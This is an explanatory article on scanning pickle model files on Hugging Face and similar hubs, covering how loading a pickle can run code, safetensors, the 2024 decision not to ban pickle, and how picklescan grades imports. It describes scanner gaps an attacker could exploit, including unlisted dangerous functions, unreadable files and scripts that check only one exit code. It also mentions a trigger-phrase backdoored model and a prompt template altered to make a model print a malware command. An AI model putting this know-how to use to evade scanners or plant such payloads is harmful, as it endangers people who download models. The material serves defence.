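# Scanning pickle files on model hubs during the move to safetensors

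## Why can loading a downloaded model run someone else's code?

Pickle scanning means checking machine-learning model files for dangerous content before anyone loads them. It exists because many people save and share their models in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions, chosen by whoever made the file, that Python carries out when it loads the file. In September 2022, Hugging Face, the company behind the largest public website for sharing models, released a safer format called safetensors, which holds only numerical weights and a description of them. The move to safetensors has taken years, and in the meantime Hugging Face and similar sites have continued to accept and scan pickle files.

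### Weights, files and hubs

A trained model is mostly a large collection of numbers, its weights, which training has adjusted until the model's outputs are useful. The weights are stored in tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions), and each tensor has a name that identifies where it belongs in the model. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, calls the whole table of names and tensors a "state dict". *Serialization semantics* (2026), PyTorch's manual page on saving and loading, includes the state dict of a toy two-layer model, which has four named tensors containing thirteen numbers in all. A large language model has billions of numbers, arranged in the same way.

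Saving a model means writing that table from memory into a file, and loading means rebuilding it from the file. The weights are only numbers, and the library supplies the code that defines the layers they fill. So in principle, a file of weights doesn't need to contain any executable code.

A model hub is a website where people upload and download model files. Training from scratch is expensive, so engineers reuse models that others have trained. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports over 1.8 million models on Hugging Face and billions of downloads a month across hubs. Most of those downloads are files from strangers. Attackers can use tricks long familiar from ordinary software, such as uploading a file under a name one letter away from a popular one.

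### The pickle machine

Pickle spread because it comes with Python and PyTorch's save function uses it by default. It can also store nearly any Python object, including objects of classes the programmer has defined. JSON, a common text format for data, supports only a few basic types, but reading an untrusted JSON file does not in itself give an attacker a way to run code.

Pickle can save many kinds of Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding them. A part of Python called the pickle machine runs these instructions, or opcodes, once each and in order. Opcodes can't loop, branch or do arithmetic. The machine keeps values in two places: a stack, where opcodes add and remove values at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for values that may be needed again. It runs each opcode as it reads it, without first checking that the rest of the file makes sense.

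*Pickle Scanning*, a page in Hugging Face's hub documentation, gives a harmless example. It saves the text "data I want to share with a friend" to a pickle file and lists the file's five opcodes.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO | Notes that the file uses version 4 of the pickle format | empty |
| FRAME | Notes the length of the block that follows, so that it can read ahead | empty |
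| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Reads the text from the file and puts it on the stack | the text |
| MEMOIZE | Copies the top of the stack into slot 0 of the memo | the text |
| STOP | Takes the top value off the stack, returns it as the result and halts | empty |

None of the five uses anything outside the file. The same is true of all text, numbers, lists and dictionaries, because pickle has its own opcodes for building them.

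The pickle machine has no opcode for a tensor, or for anything else that a library defines, so a pickle file has to refer to code elsewhere. According to the manual page for Python's *pickle* module, the file stores only the name of a function or class and the name of the module (the code file) it lives in, with none of its code. This lets a programmer fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. The opcode GLOBAL reads the two names from the file, while STACK_GLOBAL takes them from the stack. In both cases Python imports the named function or class and puts it on the stack. By default, the machine will import whatever the file names.

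The next opcodes put the function's arguments on the stack. REDUCE then removes the function and its arguments, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack. In a harmless model, REDUCE might call a PyTorch function that builds a tensor from stored numbers.

The machine has no way to distinguish functions that belong in a model from those that don't. Python includes functions that pass commands to the operating system and others that run text as a program. If a file names one of these, REDUCE calls it just as it would call the tensor builder. Although pickle stores functions by name, without their code, an attacker can still include code in the file as ordinary text, which becomes a program only when the imported function receives it. Importing can be enough even without a function call, as Hugging Face points out, because Python may run a module's code when it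 imports the module.

The same page demonstrates the effect with a second harmless file, which contains a short sentence and a call that prints a message. Loading the file prints the message and then returns the sentence, as the recipient expected. The call's result stays lower in the stack, and STOP returns only the top item. A malicious model can likewise load and work normally after running the attacker's code with all the access that the user's own program has, so examining the loaded object afterwards is too late to prevent harm.

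REDUCE is the best known of several opcodes that can be used to run code when a pickle file is loaded. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these opcodes into three groups: those that import something, those that invoke it, and those that alter an existing object. For example, NEWOBJ creates an object from an imported class, and BUILD restores an object's saved state, which can involve calling one of the object's own functions. Harmless models routinely use these opcodes, so their presence doesn't show that a file is malicious. That depends on which function the file imports and how it uses that function.

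This flaw has been known for years. Python's developers removed the last checks meant to make pickle safe for untrusted data in version 2.3, released in 2003, and the manual now carries the warning "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." Kellas and colleagues trace public demonstrations of attacks back to 2011. The warning is practical for a programmer who saves and reloads files on one computer, but it is much harder to follow on a hub, where the point is to use other people's files.

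### A pickle inside an archive

Since version 1.6, PyTorch has by default saved files as uncompressed ZIP archives rather than bare pickles. One file in the archive, data.pkl, is a pickle that describes how to put the tensors together. A folder called data holds the raw numbers, with a separate numbered file for each block of storage, and two small entries record the format version and byte order. Only the pickle contains opcodes, so the rest of the archive is inert.

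Before the pickle machine starts, the framework must recognise the kind of archive, find the pickle and unpack it. The machine then interprets the opcodes, and the resulting objects make up the model. The steps by which a framework finds, unpacks and reads the pickle are its loading path. Loading paths differ between frameworks, and some frameworks accept other containers, such as TAR archives or compressed files. A scanner has to follow the same loading path as the framework. If it unpacks the file differently, it may examine the wrong data or miss a pickle that PyTorch finds and runs.

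A file's extension doesn't reliably show whether loading it requires pickle. Qin and colleagues tested how 1,266 Hugging Face files load, all with extensions associated with pickle but no valid scan result from the site. Of these, 685 needed pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file has three parts, according to *Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's technical documentation for the format. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header follows, written in JSON, and lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and where its data begin and end. Everything after the header is raw numbers. For instance, a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256 contains 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes, so its end position must be 8,192 bytes after its start.

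The safetensors format has no opcodes, no imports and no functions to call, so a loader only reads the header and copies numbers. The header is limited to 100 megabytes so that nobody can overwhelm a loader with an enormous one. It must also account for every byte of the data that follows it, which prevents anyone from hiding a second file between tensors. Independent auditors have reviewed the format, and Kellas and colleagues treat it as secure on that basis.

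Safetensors is less flexible than pickle because it cannot store custom Python objects, and some libraries save more than plain tensors. The loader also does not check whether the tensor values make sense, so a model that someone has trained to misbehave will still load. Safetensors files can also load faster than pickle files. Hugging Face reports that loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors, compared with ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files.

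### Three kinds of protection

Safetensors and GGUF, which is popular for running language models, are data-only formats. They remove the danger that loading a model will run someone else's code, but only if the publisher uses one of them or someone converts the file.

A restricted loader works on the downloader's computer instead. It still reads pickle but refuses any import outside a fixed list. Python lets a programmer build one by replacing the step that fetches imports, and the example in the manual permits only five harmless built-in types. PyTorch's version is the weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6. It accepts the functions and classes that a plain state dict needs, plus some basic types, and fetches nothing new while loading. According to PyTorch, the mode does not stop a file from exhausting the computer's resources, and memory corruption, another route for attackers,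 might still be possible.

The larger problem with restricted loaders is that they reject legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories (model folders on the hub) that offered only pickle files, and traced the imports in 1,426 of them. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one model used an import that the weights-only mode refuses by default. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the last month of the study. A user whose model is rejected can add the import to the list of allowed imports or turn the protection off, and some libraries have turned it off for their users. One is flair, a text-analysis library whose own models need imports outside PyTorch's list.

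The remaining option is a scanner, a program that inspects a model file for dangerous content before anyone loads it. Because the opcodes form a plain list, a scanner can read them from the first to STOP and note every import without executing any of them. On a hub, the scanner runs after the upload and the site shows the result beside the file, so publishers can keep their format and downloaders can keep their software. But the result doesn't stop anyone from loading the file, and someone has to interpret it. Hugging Face's scanner marked some imports as suspicious in one of flair's models, which finds names in English text and has had over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless only by going through its operations and then reading the library's source code, which few users will do.

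### Lists and error rates

Restricted loaders and scanners both need a rule for judging imports, and nearly all of them use a list. A denylist contains imports considered dangerous, and the tool lets everything else through or labels it "unknown". An allowlist contains imports considered safe, and the tool flags or refuses everything else. If a file imports a function from an obscure library that can run system commands, and neither list mentions it, a tool with a denylist won't block it, while a tool with an allowlist will flag or refuse it, along with any harmless function missing from the list. Denylists therefore tend to miss attacks, and allowlists tend to raise false alarms. Picklescan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

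A hypothetical example shows how three measures of a scanner's performance fit together. A hub receives 200 pickle files, 190 harmless and 10 malicious. The scanner finishes analyzing 188 of them and fails to finish the other 12, of which 10 are harmless and 2 are malicious.

- Scan coverage is the share of files for which the scanner finishes and gives a verdict: 188 of 200, or 94%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. If it flags 45 of the 180 harmless files it scanned, the rate is 25%.
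- The miss rate is the share of malicious files that it passes as harmless. If it passes 1 of the 8 malicious files it scanned, the rate is 12.5%.

If the two unscanned malicious files count as misses, the miss rate rises to 3 in 10. Whether they should count depends on what the hub does with a file it cannot scan. Blocking the file protects every user, but publishing it without a label exposes a careless user just as a miss would. Qin and colleagues calculate both error rates over successfully scanned files only and report coverage separately, so a low miss rate in their results means little where coverage is also low.

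The rates also don't show how much work the alarms cause. The scanner in the example flagged 52 files, of which only 7 are malicious, so a reviewer must clear 45 harmless files to find those 7. Malicious files are probably much rarer on a real hub than one in twenty. If one file in a thousand were malicious, the same scanner would raise nearly 300 false alarms for every malicious file it caught.

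## Why did Hugging Face scan pickle files instead of banning them?

Hugging Face considered banning pickle files, which would have removed the need to scan them and clear false alarms, but decided against it, at least for the time being. It explained the decision in an April 2024 blog post, *Hugging Face partners with Wiz Research to Improve AI Security*, after outside researchers had used pickle to run their own code on its servers.

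### The decision of April 2024

The researchers worked for Wiz, a cloud security company. Hugging Face stores models and also runs them on servers that customers share, and Wiz wanted to know whether a malicious customer could use those servers to reach other customers' data. The team used a specially made model file to gain access to Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*, Wiz published the work on April 4 and said that an attacker might take over the shared servers that run models and the shared systems that build and deploy software. Hugging Face had fixed the flaws by the time it wrote about them, but the work showed that pickle could endanger the host as well as the people who download from it.

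Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing about them, or allow them while reducing the risk as far as practicable. It chose the third "for now". It argued mainly that people knew pickle was insecure but used it anyway out of habit, often for tests or other low-risk work where they preferred a familiar format to a secure one.

The company then listed what it had done to make the middle ground tolerable:

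- It had documented the risks.
- It had developed automated scanning tools, and it put warning labels on models in which they found problems.
- It had provided safetensors as an alternative and made it a "first class citizen" on the hub, partly to protect people who might not understand the danger.
- It had separated and hardened the parts of its own systems where models run.

Only the last of these works regardless of what publishers and downloaders do, and it protects Hugging Face's servers, not the downloader's computer.

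Hugging Face wrote that ending support for pickle was "not out of the question", though it would have to balance the effect on the community. Nicolas Patry, who created safetensors, asked for a stronger message at the end of the post, saying that users should start replacing their pickle files because pickle "may be unsupported in the near future". The post also advised against using pickle in production.

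In the post, Hugging Face also complained that open-source projects upstream of the hub, along with large technology and security firms, had been "largely silent on contributing to solutions" and had left the company to work out and pay for a policy. The complaint has some merit, since a hub can't change PyTorch's default format. But it is slightly at odds with Hugging Face's acknowledgment earlier in the post that the scanner had begun with a developer at Microsoft.

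### A scanner and a replacement in the same month

By April 2024, Hugging Face had been scanning pickle files as a middle ground for about a year and a half. Matthieu Maitre of Microsoft had started picklescan, and Hugging Face joined that project instead of continuing with its own internal version of the tool. The first public version came out on September 5, 2022, according to the release history on piwheels' *picklescan* page. Version 0.0.2 followed a day later, and its description on PyPI's *Python Pickle Malware Scanner* page already cites Hugging Face's documentation of its own pickle scanning, by Luc Georges. So the hub was scanning pickle files by early September 2022 at the latest.

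In the first step of that version's instructions, the user scans a demonstration file on Hugging Face called "totally-harmless-model", which picklescan flags because it imports a Python function that runs text as code. A month later, version 0.0.3 added support for PyTorch's older file format and an option to list a file's imports. The changelog in Safety CLI's *Picklescan* entry credits both to a contributor with the username McPatate.

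Hugging Face released safetensors in the same month as the first version of picklescan. Banning pickle files then would have pushed every publisher towards a format that was a few weeks old and had not been audited by any outsider, so scanning was almost the only thing the hub could do about the pickle files it already had.

In 2023, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find imprecise wording in the format's specification and missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. The developers fixed both problems. The three organizations acknowledged that no audit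 can prove the absence of flaws, but they considered this one sufficient to make safetensors the default.

Hugging Face planned to switch to safetensors in stages. Transformers, its library for running models, already loaded safetensors files by default if the user had installed the safetensors library. Next, installing transformers would automatically install that library too. Transformers would start saving new models as safetensors by default only some months later, once enough people had the library to open them, including people on fairly old versions of transformers.

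If publishers switch to safetensors before downloaders update their software, the downloaders get files they can't open. A ban on pickle files would have forced everyone to switch at once. For the PyTorch files already on the hub, EleutherAI acknowledged that "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files."

### What a hub can do with a finding

When a scanner finds something in a file, the hub can show the finding, warn about it, block the download, remove the file or convert the model to a safer format. Hugging Face has mostly shown findings and warned users about them.

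Hugging Face extracts the imports from every uploaded pickle file, displays them next to the file, and highlights suspicious ones. This helps users who know which Python functions a model should need. Hugging Face warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof". The company does not audit Python packages, maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and leaves users to decide whether a file is safe.

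The scan label is easier to read than a list of imports. Of the 8,859 pickle-type files with a hub scan result that Qin and colleagues examined, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Trail of Bits, the firm that had audited safetensors, thinks labels are too weak a response. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), which introduces the firm's own competing scanner, describes the warning as a little tag beside the file and argues that people who download public models have "little to no protection".

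Blocking would be a stronger response, and those counts give an idea of how many files it would affect. If Hugging Face withheld every file that lacked a "safe" label, it would withhold 3,019 of the 8,859, about a third, most of them probably harmless. If it withheld only the files marked "unsafe", it would affect about one in 420. Compatibility is therefore a good argument against the first policy but a rather poor one against the second. Hugging Face's documentation gives another reason for caution. Its *Third-party scanner* page on the security company JFrog, one of its scanning partners, says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious", so an automatic block would sometimes penalize an innocent publisher.

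Companies can set up their own blocking. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes routing all downloads through a private server that refuses any model without a "safe" result from Hugging Face. Cloudsmith sells such a service. This protects employees of companies that set it up, but not a student downloading models to a laptop, and it depends on Hugging Face's scan results being correct.

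Hugging Face removes malicious models, typically after someone reports them. It quickly took down two that the security firm ReversingLabs reported on January 20, 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. In November 2026, it disabled 13 malicious repositories on the day the attack began, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Removal doesn't protect anyone who has already loaded the file.

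Hugging Face has been less consistent about models whose output is dangerous than about files with hidden code. Its content policy forbids models designed to generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the company had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks and left similar ones online. The company did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

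Conversion is the only response that keeps the model available and removes the pickle. The security company Checkmarx has described Hugging Face as moving models from pickle to safetensors. But someone has to load the pickle to convert it, and that person takes on the risk unless a restricted loader accepts the file. Downloaders benefit only if they choose the safetensors file over the pickle.

### For and against a ban

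The argument for a ban is that pickle's security flaw has been known for years, and the first piece of advice in Hugging Face's own documentation is "Don't use pickle." By continuing to accept the files, the hub leaves users open to a known kind of attack and expects them to judge the remaining risk, though many have never heard of opcodes. Accepting the files may also give publishers less reason to switch to safetensors.

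A sudden ban on pickle files would break research code and products that depend on them. Repositories with pickle models account for more than 2.1 billion downloads a month from Hugging Face. Many of the popular ones offer no other format, and their publishers may have lost interest years ago. Models with custom Python objects could not switch to safetensors at all. A ban would also take the choice away from people who load only their own models.

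A ban might also have pushed the files to less secure hubs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares several hubs and finds that only Hugging Face had active, documented scanning. The others more or less did what Hugging Face called doing nothing. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub did no systematic scanning and relied on the formats their frameworks control. Kaggle relied on its community and on the isolation of its online notebooks, while PyTorch Hub ran Python code straight from repositories with no protection of its own.

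A ban on pickle would not stop malicious uploads. The 13 repositories in the November 2026 attack used custom Python files, which run if the user has told the loading software to trust a model's own code. Three days after that attack, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub had found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker had hidden a Windows trojan at the end of GGUF files and later altered the template that formats each prompt so that the model would print a command for unpacking the trojan.

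I would not put much weight on these cases as an argument for keeping pickle, however.

Each of these attacks requires the victim to do more than load a model, either by switching on a setting or by running a command that the model has printed. A pickle attack requires no such step unless the victim uses a restricted loader. Banning pickle files would therefore leave attackers with harder methods.

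The three options of April 2024 also leave out partial bans. Hugging Face could have refused new pickle uploads and left old files in place, or refused new ones only when the model consisted of plain tensors that safetensors can hold. Either rule would have avoided breaking existing downloads, the most serious harm of a complete ban, though publishers with old tools would still have had to update them. The post does not discuss a partial ban, and its argument against banning pickle "entirely" does not show whether one would have worked.

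### The policy in late 2026

In April 2024, Hugging Face gave no end date for pickle, and its documentation still had none in July 2026. More than two and a half years have passed since Patry referred to the "near future". Qin and colleagues' October 2026 study describes a hub that still hosts pickle files and labels them.

Hugging Face's documentation on pickle is out of date. In July 2026 the company still wrote on its pickle page that it was "experimenting with" safetensors, as it had in March 2025. It also describes safer loading in PyTorch as an open discussion, although weights-only mode is now the default, and predicts that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon".

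By then safetensors was no longer experimental. It had joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The wording probably reflects neglect rather than a considered view of the format. But clear documentation was one of the measures Hugging Face offered in place of a ban, and a newcomer who read this page would have thought the safe alternative was unfinished.

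On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The sale has not happened yet, but it could change Hugging Face's policy. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised an open platform on which developers would choose their own models and frameworks, and mentioned safety among the things Nvidia could help improve. The announcement contains nothing about pickle or file formats.

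Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed as of December 4, although some reports have referred to it as if it were complete. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies were aiming to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval. In October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Until the deal closes, Hugging Face decides what to do about pickle files.

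## How does picklescan decide what to flag?

Picklescan flags a pickle file based on the names of the functions and classes it imports. It reads the file's instructions without running them, lists the imports, and looks up each one in an allowlist and a denylist. Version 1.0.4 was released on March 2, 2026, according to piwheels, and its README is on the PyPI page *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. Hugging Face runs its own installation on the hub. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested that installation as a separate scanner from the open-source release.

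### From a file to a list of imports

A user can point picklescan at a file, a folder, a web address or a Hugging Face repository. For each file, picklescan first determines the format. GCVE's *GHSA jgw4 cr84 mqxg*, a security advisory about an earlier version, quotes the code for this step. Picklescan checks the file's extension first. It reads files with a PyTorch extension, such as .bin or .pt, as PyTorch models, and files with an extension used by NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, as NumPy arrays. If a file has any other extension, picklescan tests whether it is a ZIP archive and, if it isn't, reads it as a bare pickle.

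If the file is an archive, picklescan looks for the pickle inside and reports its findings under that pickle's path. In the README's example, the finding is for archive/data.pkl within pytorch_model.bin. Picklescan has sometimes failed at this step when archives were damaged or unusual.

Once it has the pickle, picklescan reads the opcodes with genops, from Python's pickletools module. Genops goes through the file from beginning to end and returns each opcode with any data that belongs to it. It has no stack and fetches nothing, so at GLOBAL it only returns the opcode and the two names that follow it in the file. Real Python points out that genops is safe to use on untrusted files because it never reconstructs any object in the pickle.

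Picklescan then picks out the imports. This is simple for GLOBAL, because the module and function names are part of the instruction. STACK_GLOBAL takes the names from the stack, but genops doesn't track the stack, so picklescan looks back through the earlier opcodes for the two strings that would be on top of it at that point. Corgea's *Picklescan has pickle parsing logic flaw that leads to malicious pickle file* describes this search and reports a mistake in it.

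The result is a list of module-name pairs. It is usually short, even for a very large model, because a file with hundreds of tensors builds them all with the same function. Trail of Bits found that most pickle files from the most downloaded models on Hugging Face use the same few imports. A modest allowlist therefore covers a large share of what people download, which makes it practical to judge files by the names they import.

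### Two lists and three grades

Picklescan's main source file contains both an allow-list, `_safe_globals`, and a block-list, `_unsafe_globals`. Each block-list entry consists of a module and either the names of specific functions or an asterisk, which covers everything in the module.

An asterisk doesn't suit modules that contain both dangerous and harmless functions. Python's module of built-in functions, for instance, includes exec, which runs text as a program, and set, which makes a collection without duplicates. One Hugging Face file page shows a YOLO model, which finds objects in images, importing set from that module. An asterisk would flag that model along with the attacks, so the denylist has to name exec, eval and similar functions one by one.

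Picklescan originally looked up each module by its exact name, so an entry for asyncio, a standard Python module, did not match imports from asyncio.unix_events, a module inside it. According to Miggo's *GHSA hf6h 9wq7 hmjg*, a patch fixed this by also checking whether a module's parent is listed.

Picklescan grades each import as safe if it is on the allowlist, dangerous if it is on the denylist, and suspicious if it is on neither. "Suspicious" is a rather misleading label, since it means only that the import is unlisted.

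Some unlisted imports have turned out to be dangerous. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 1790* describes one of them, pty.spawn, a function in Python's standard library that can start other programs. Picklescan graded it as only suspicious, and the suggested fix added one line to the denylist.

The maintainers add most such entries in response to reports. Their notes describe a fixed routine: make a sample pickle that imports the function, write a test that expects the grade "dangerous", check that the test fails, add the entry, and check that the test now passes. The tests keep old gaps from reopening by accident, but the routine starts only after someone has found a gap.

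The original argument for the method came from Luc Georges, who wrote Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning. He reasoned that a pickle that uses eval always contains a trace of the eval import, so reading the opcodes should reveal it. This is a good argument for functions on the denylist. It is weaker for a library function that calls eval internally, because the pickle then contains only the library function's name. Researchers have found a good number of such functions that the lists miss.

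### Clean, infected and failed

At the end of a scan, picklescan prints each dangerous import it found and a summary with the number of files scanned, the number infected and the number of dangerous imports. It also returns an exit code, a number that other programs can read to learn the result. The README lists three codes, modelled on those of the antivirus program ClamAV: 0 if the scan found no malware, 1 if it found some, and 2 if the scan failed.

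Picklescan's three grades don't correspond to its three exit codes. In another advisory, Corgea notes that picklescan marks unknown imports as suspicious but doesn't count them as issues. A file whose only oddity is an unknown import therefore ends with code 0, the same as a file whose imports are all on the allowlist. The full list of imports shows the difference, but a script that checks only the exit code won't detect it.

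Code 2 means that the scan failed. In the source code that GCVE quotes, a file with a PyTorch extension but unrecognizable contents produced a result with no imports and an error flag. A harmless file containing only text and numbers also has no imports, so only the flag distinguishes a failed scan from a successful one that found no imports. The advisory suggested that picklescan try its other reading methods before returning an error. Password-protected ZIP files also caused problems until version 0.0.24, released in March 2025, which handles them "gracefully" according to the changelog that Safety reproduces.

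If a company's automated download script rejects files only on code 1, it accepts every file that picklescan failed to read, including any that an attacker made unreadable on purpose. The script should accept only code 0. Even then, the result applies only to the files picklescan examined. Users can exclude files and folders by name, and picklescan skips everything in an excluded folder.

### Three files from start to finish

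The imports in three files show how the steps fit together. The first is an ordinary file of PyTorch weights. The second is encoder.pkl, a 270-byte file with four imports on a Hugging Face page. The example assumes that the allowlist covers its three NumPy imports and that the fourth import is on neither list. The third is Hugging Face's demonstration file, which prints a message when loaded.

| File | Imports | Grades | Exit code |
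|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch weights | collections.OrderedDict, torch.FloatStorage, torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2 | all safe | 0 |
| encoder.pkl | numpy.dtype, numpy.ndarray, numpy.core.multiarray._reconstruct, sklearn.preprocessing._label.LabelEncoder | three safe, one suspicious | 0 |
| Demonstration file | \_\_builtin\_\_.exec | dangerous | 1 |

The weights file has the extension .bin, so picklescan treats it as a PyTorch model, opens the ZIP archive and finds data.pkl. It uses genops to read the opcodes and finds three different imports. OrderedDict is the table that holds the named tensors, FloatStorage identifies a block of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the third import is the function that assembles a tensor from such a block. A plain state dict needs few other imports. All three are on the allowlist, so picklescan reports nothing.

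Picklescan reads encoder.pkl directly as a pickle because the file isn't a ZIP archive and doesn't have a PyTorch or NumPy extension. The three NumPy imports rebuild an array. LabelEncoder comes from scikit-learn, a widely used library for simpler kinds of machine learning, and converts category names such as "cat" and "dog" to numbers. Anyone who has used scikit-learn would recognize the class, but picklescan relies only on its lists, so it grades the class as suspicious and still exits with code 0.

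Picklescan reads the demonstration file in the same way as encoder.pkl. The first opcode is GLOBAL, with the names \_\_builtin\_\_ and exec. (The module is now called builtins, but Python still accepts the old name in pickle files, so the denylist has to cover both.) Picklescan grades the import as dangerous, counts the file as infected and returns code 1. The code that exec would run only prints a joke, but picklescan doesn't take that code into account, so the verdict would be the same if it deleted the user's files.

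A strict mode that treated unknown imports as dangerous would change the result for only one of the three files. Encoder.pkl would fail, while the weights would still pass and the demonstration file would still be flagged. Both Corgea and OSV's *PYSEC 2026 456* recommend making this the default, since it would stop attackers from using dangerous functions that nobody had listed. The README for version 1.0.4 doesn't describe such a setting. Picklescan has had an option to list every import since 2022, so a user who wants strictness can refuse any file with an import that isn't on their own list of allowed imports.

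Georges proposed something similar for the hub itself. A file would list the permitted imports, and the scanner would mark a model as dangerous if it imported anything else. The file would be modelled on the lists of files that the version-control tool Git should ignore. One line could permit a whole library, such as NumPy. This would deal with the LabelEncoder problem without a central list of every harmless class. But if publishers wrote the lists for their own models, an attacker could write one too, so somebody else would have to check them.

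### What appears on the file page

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that every commit, or saved change to a repository, triggers a scan, which can take a few minutes. The results appear beside the individual files. Since a redesign of the display, files that have been through an import scan also have a button marked "Pickle". It opens a list with a heading such as "Detected Pickle imports (4)", the full name of each import, and a link that reads "How to fix it?". The list highlights suspicious imports.

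For encoder.pkl, a visitor has four imports to consider, one of them possibly unfamiliar. Other files take longer to check. The page with the YOLO model also has a file called hand_yolov8s.pt with 24 imports, and the model beside it imports standard PyTorch functions and about a dozen classes for individual parts of the network.

The hub's three labels, "safe", "caution" and "unsafe", seem to correspond to picklescan's three grades. Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning gives no rule for converting grades into labels, but the worst import in a file probably sets its label. A single dangerous import would make the file "unsafe"; otherwise, a single unknown import would make it "caution".

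Qin and colleagues' results fit this reading. They ran picklescan themselves on the 21 files that the hub had labelled "unsafe", and it flagged all of them. Most were YOLO models that import getattr, a built-in function that picklescan reports as dangerous. If "caution" does mean an unlisted import, the 2,998 files with that label are roughly the ones that a strict mode would reject.

Files from well-known publishers appear under all three labels. Among the files Qin and colleagues counted, the most popular "safe" file came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month, while the most popular "caution" file came from Nvidia and had 1.5 million. One "unsafe" file, from the developers of the protein-design model BoltzGen, had about 600,000. A "caution" label on a large company's file most likely means that its engineers used a class they wrote themselves.

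Some files have no label, which Hugging Face says can mean that the scan is still running, hasn't started, or ended in an error. On the command line, picklescan gives a failed scan its own exit code, but on the hub a visitor can't tell whether a scan failed or is still pending. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid result. The most popular came from IBM's Granite project and had 2.6 million downloads a month. When they ran picklescan on all 685 files, it completed its analysis of 98.4% of them. So the missing labels probably had more to do with how the hub schedules or records its scans than with files that picklescan can't read.

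If any file in a repository is unsafe, the hub also shows a warning for the repository. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears safe again, but this isn't always easy. In *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked on the company's forum whether a flagged 485-megabyte pickle file would lead to the loss of the account. The reply was that the label was "just an warning" to users and the owner. Harsh12 then pointed out that the app would stop working without the file.

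All of this appears only on the page, so many engineers never see it because they download models with a command or a line of code. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, one such user wanted to check the results before downloading anything. Another user found that Hugging Face's API can return them with the list of a repository's files if the program specifically requests them. The hub then sends 50 files at a time instead of 1,000, because looking up the extra information takes more computing resources.

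### What the scan leaves out

Picklescan grades imports by name alone, regardless of what arguments a function receives or how the file uses it. Its message for getattr, for example, is the same in every file. Hugging Face's page suggests that the scan can reveal whether REDUCE will call a dangerous function. The opcodes do contain that information, but picklescan doesn't use it.

Getattr fetches a named part of an object. Qin and colleagues found one YOLO model that uses it to fetch the function that runs part of the network, and a language model that uses it to look up two training settings. An attacker could use it to fetch something harmful. The arguments distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones, and OSV's advisory recommends that picklescan start examining them.

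Picklescan also never opens the libraries that a file imports from, and the code that runs is whatever version the downloader has installed. An allowlist entry therefore reflects someone's judgment of a function as it was when they added the entry. Hugging Face's disclaimer that its lists are best-effort applies to this gap, and the company invites users to email it about anything that looks unsafe. Liu and colleagues object that most users don't know enough about security to judge an import that neither list covers.

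The weights don't affect picklescan's result. Suppose someone retrains a model to give bad medical advice whenever a question contains a certain phrase. The retrained file has different weights but needs the same three imports to load them, so picklescan gives it the same clean result as the original.

Picklescan also doesn't examine code in the repository that isn't in a pickle, such as the custom Python files that the attackers used in November 2026. It skips such code even when the code is in the same folder as a weights file labeled "safe".

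## What do the commercial and antivirus scanners on model hubs add?

Picklescan reads only pickle files and classifies them by the names they import. Between October 2024 and October 2025, Hugging Face added two commercial scanners, an improved version of the antivirus program ClamAV, and a link to the malware database VirusTotal. Together they cover many more file formats, and some check more than import names. Most published figures about them come from companies that sell scanning.

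### Guardian

Protect AI, a machine-learning security company, criticized Hugging Face's scanning before becoming its partner. It ran its free scanner, ModelScan, on more than 400,000 models from the hub. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that 3,354 of them, less than 1%, used functions that could run arbitrary code when someone loaded or used the model. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those as unsafe.

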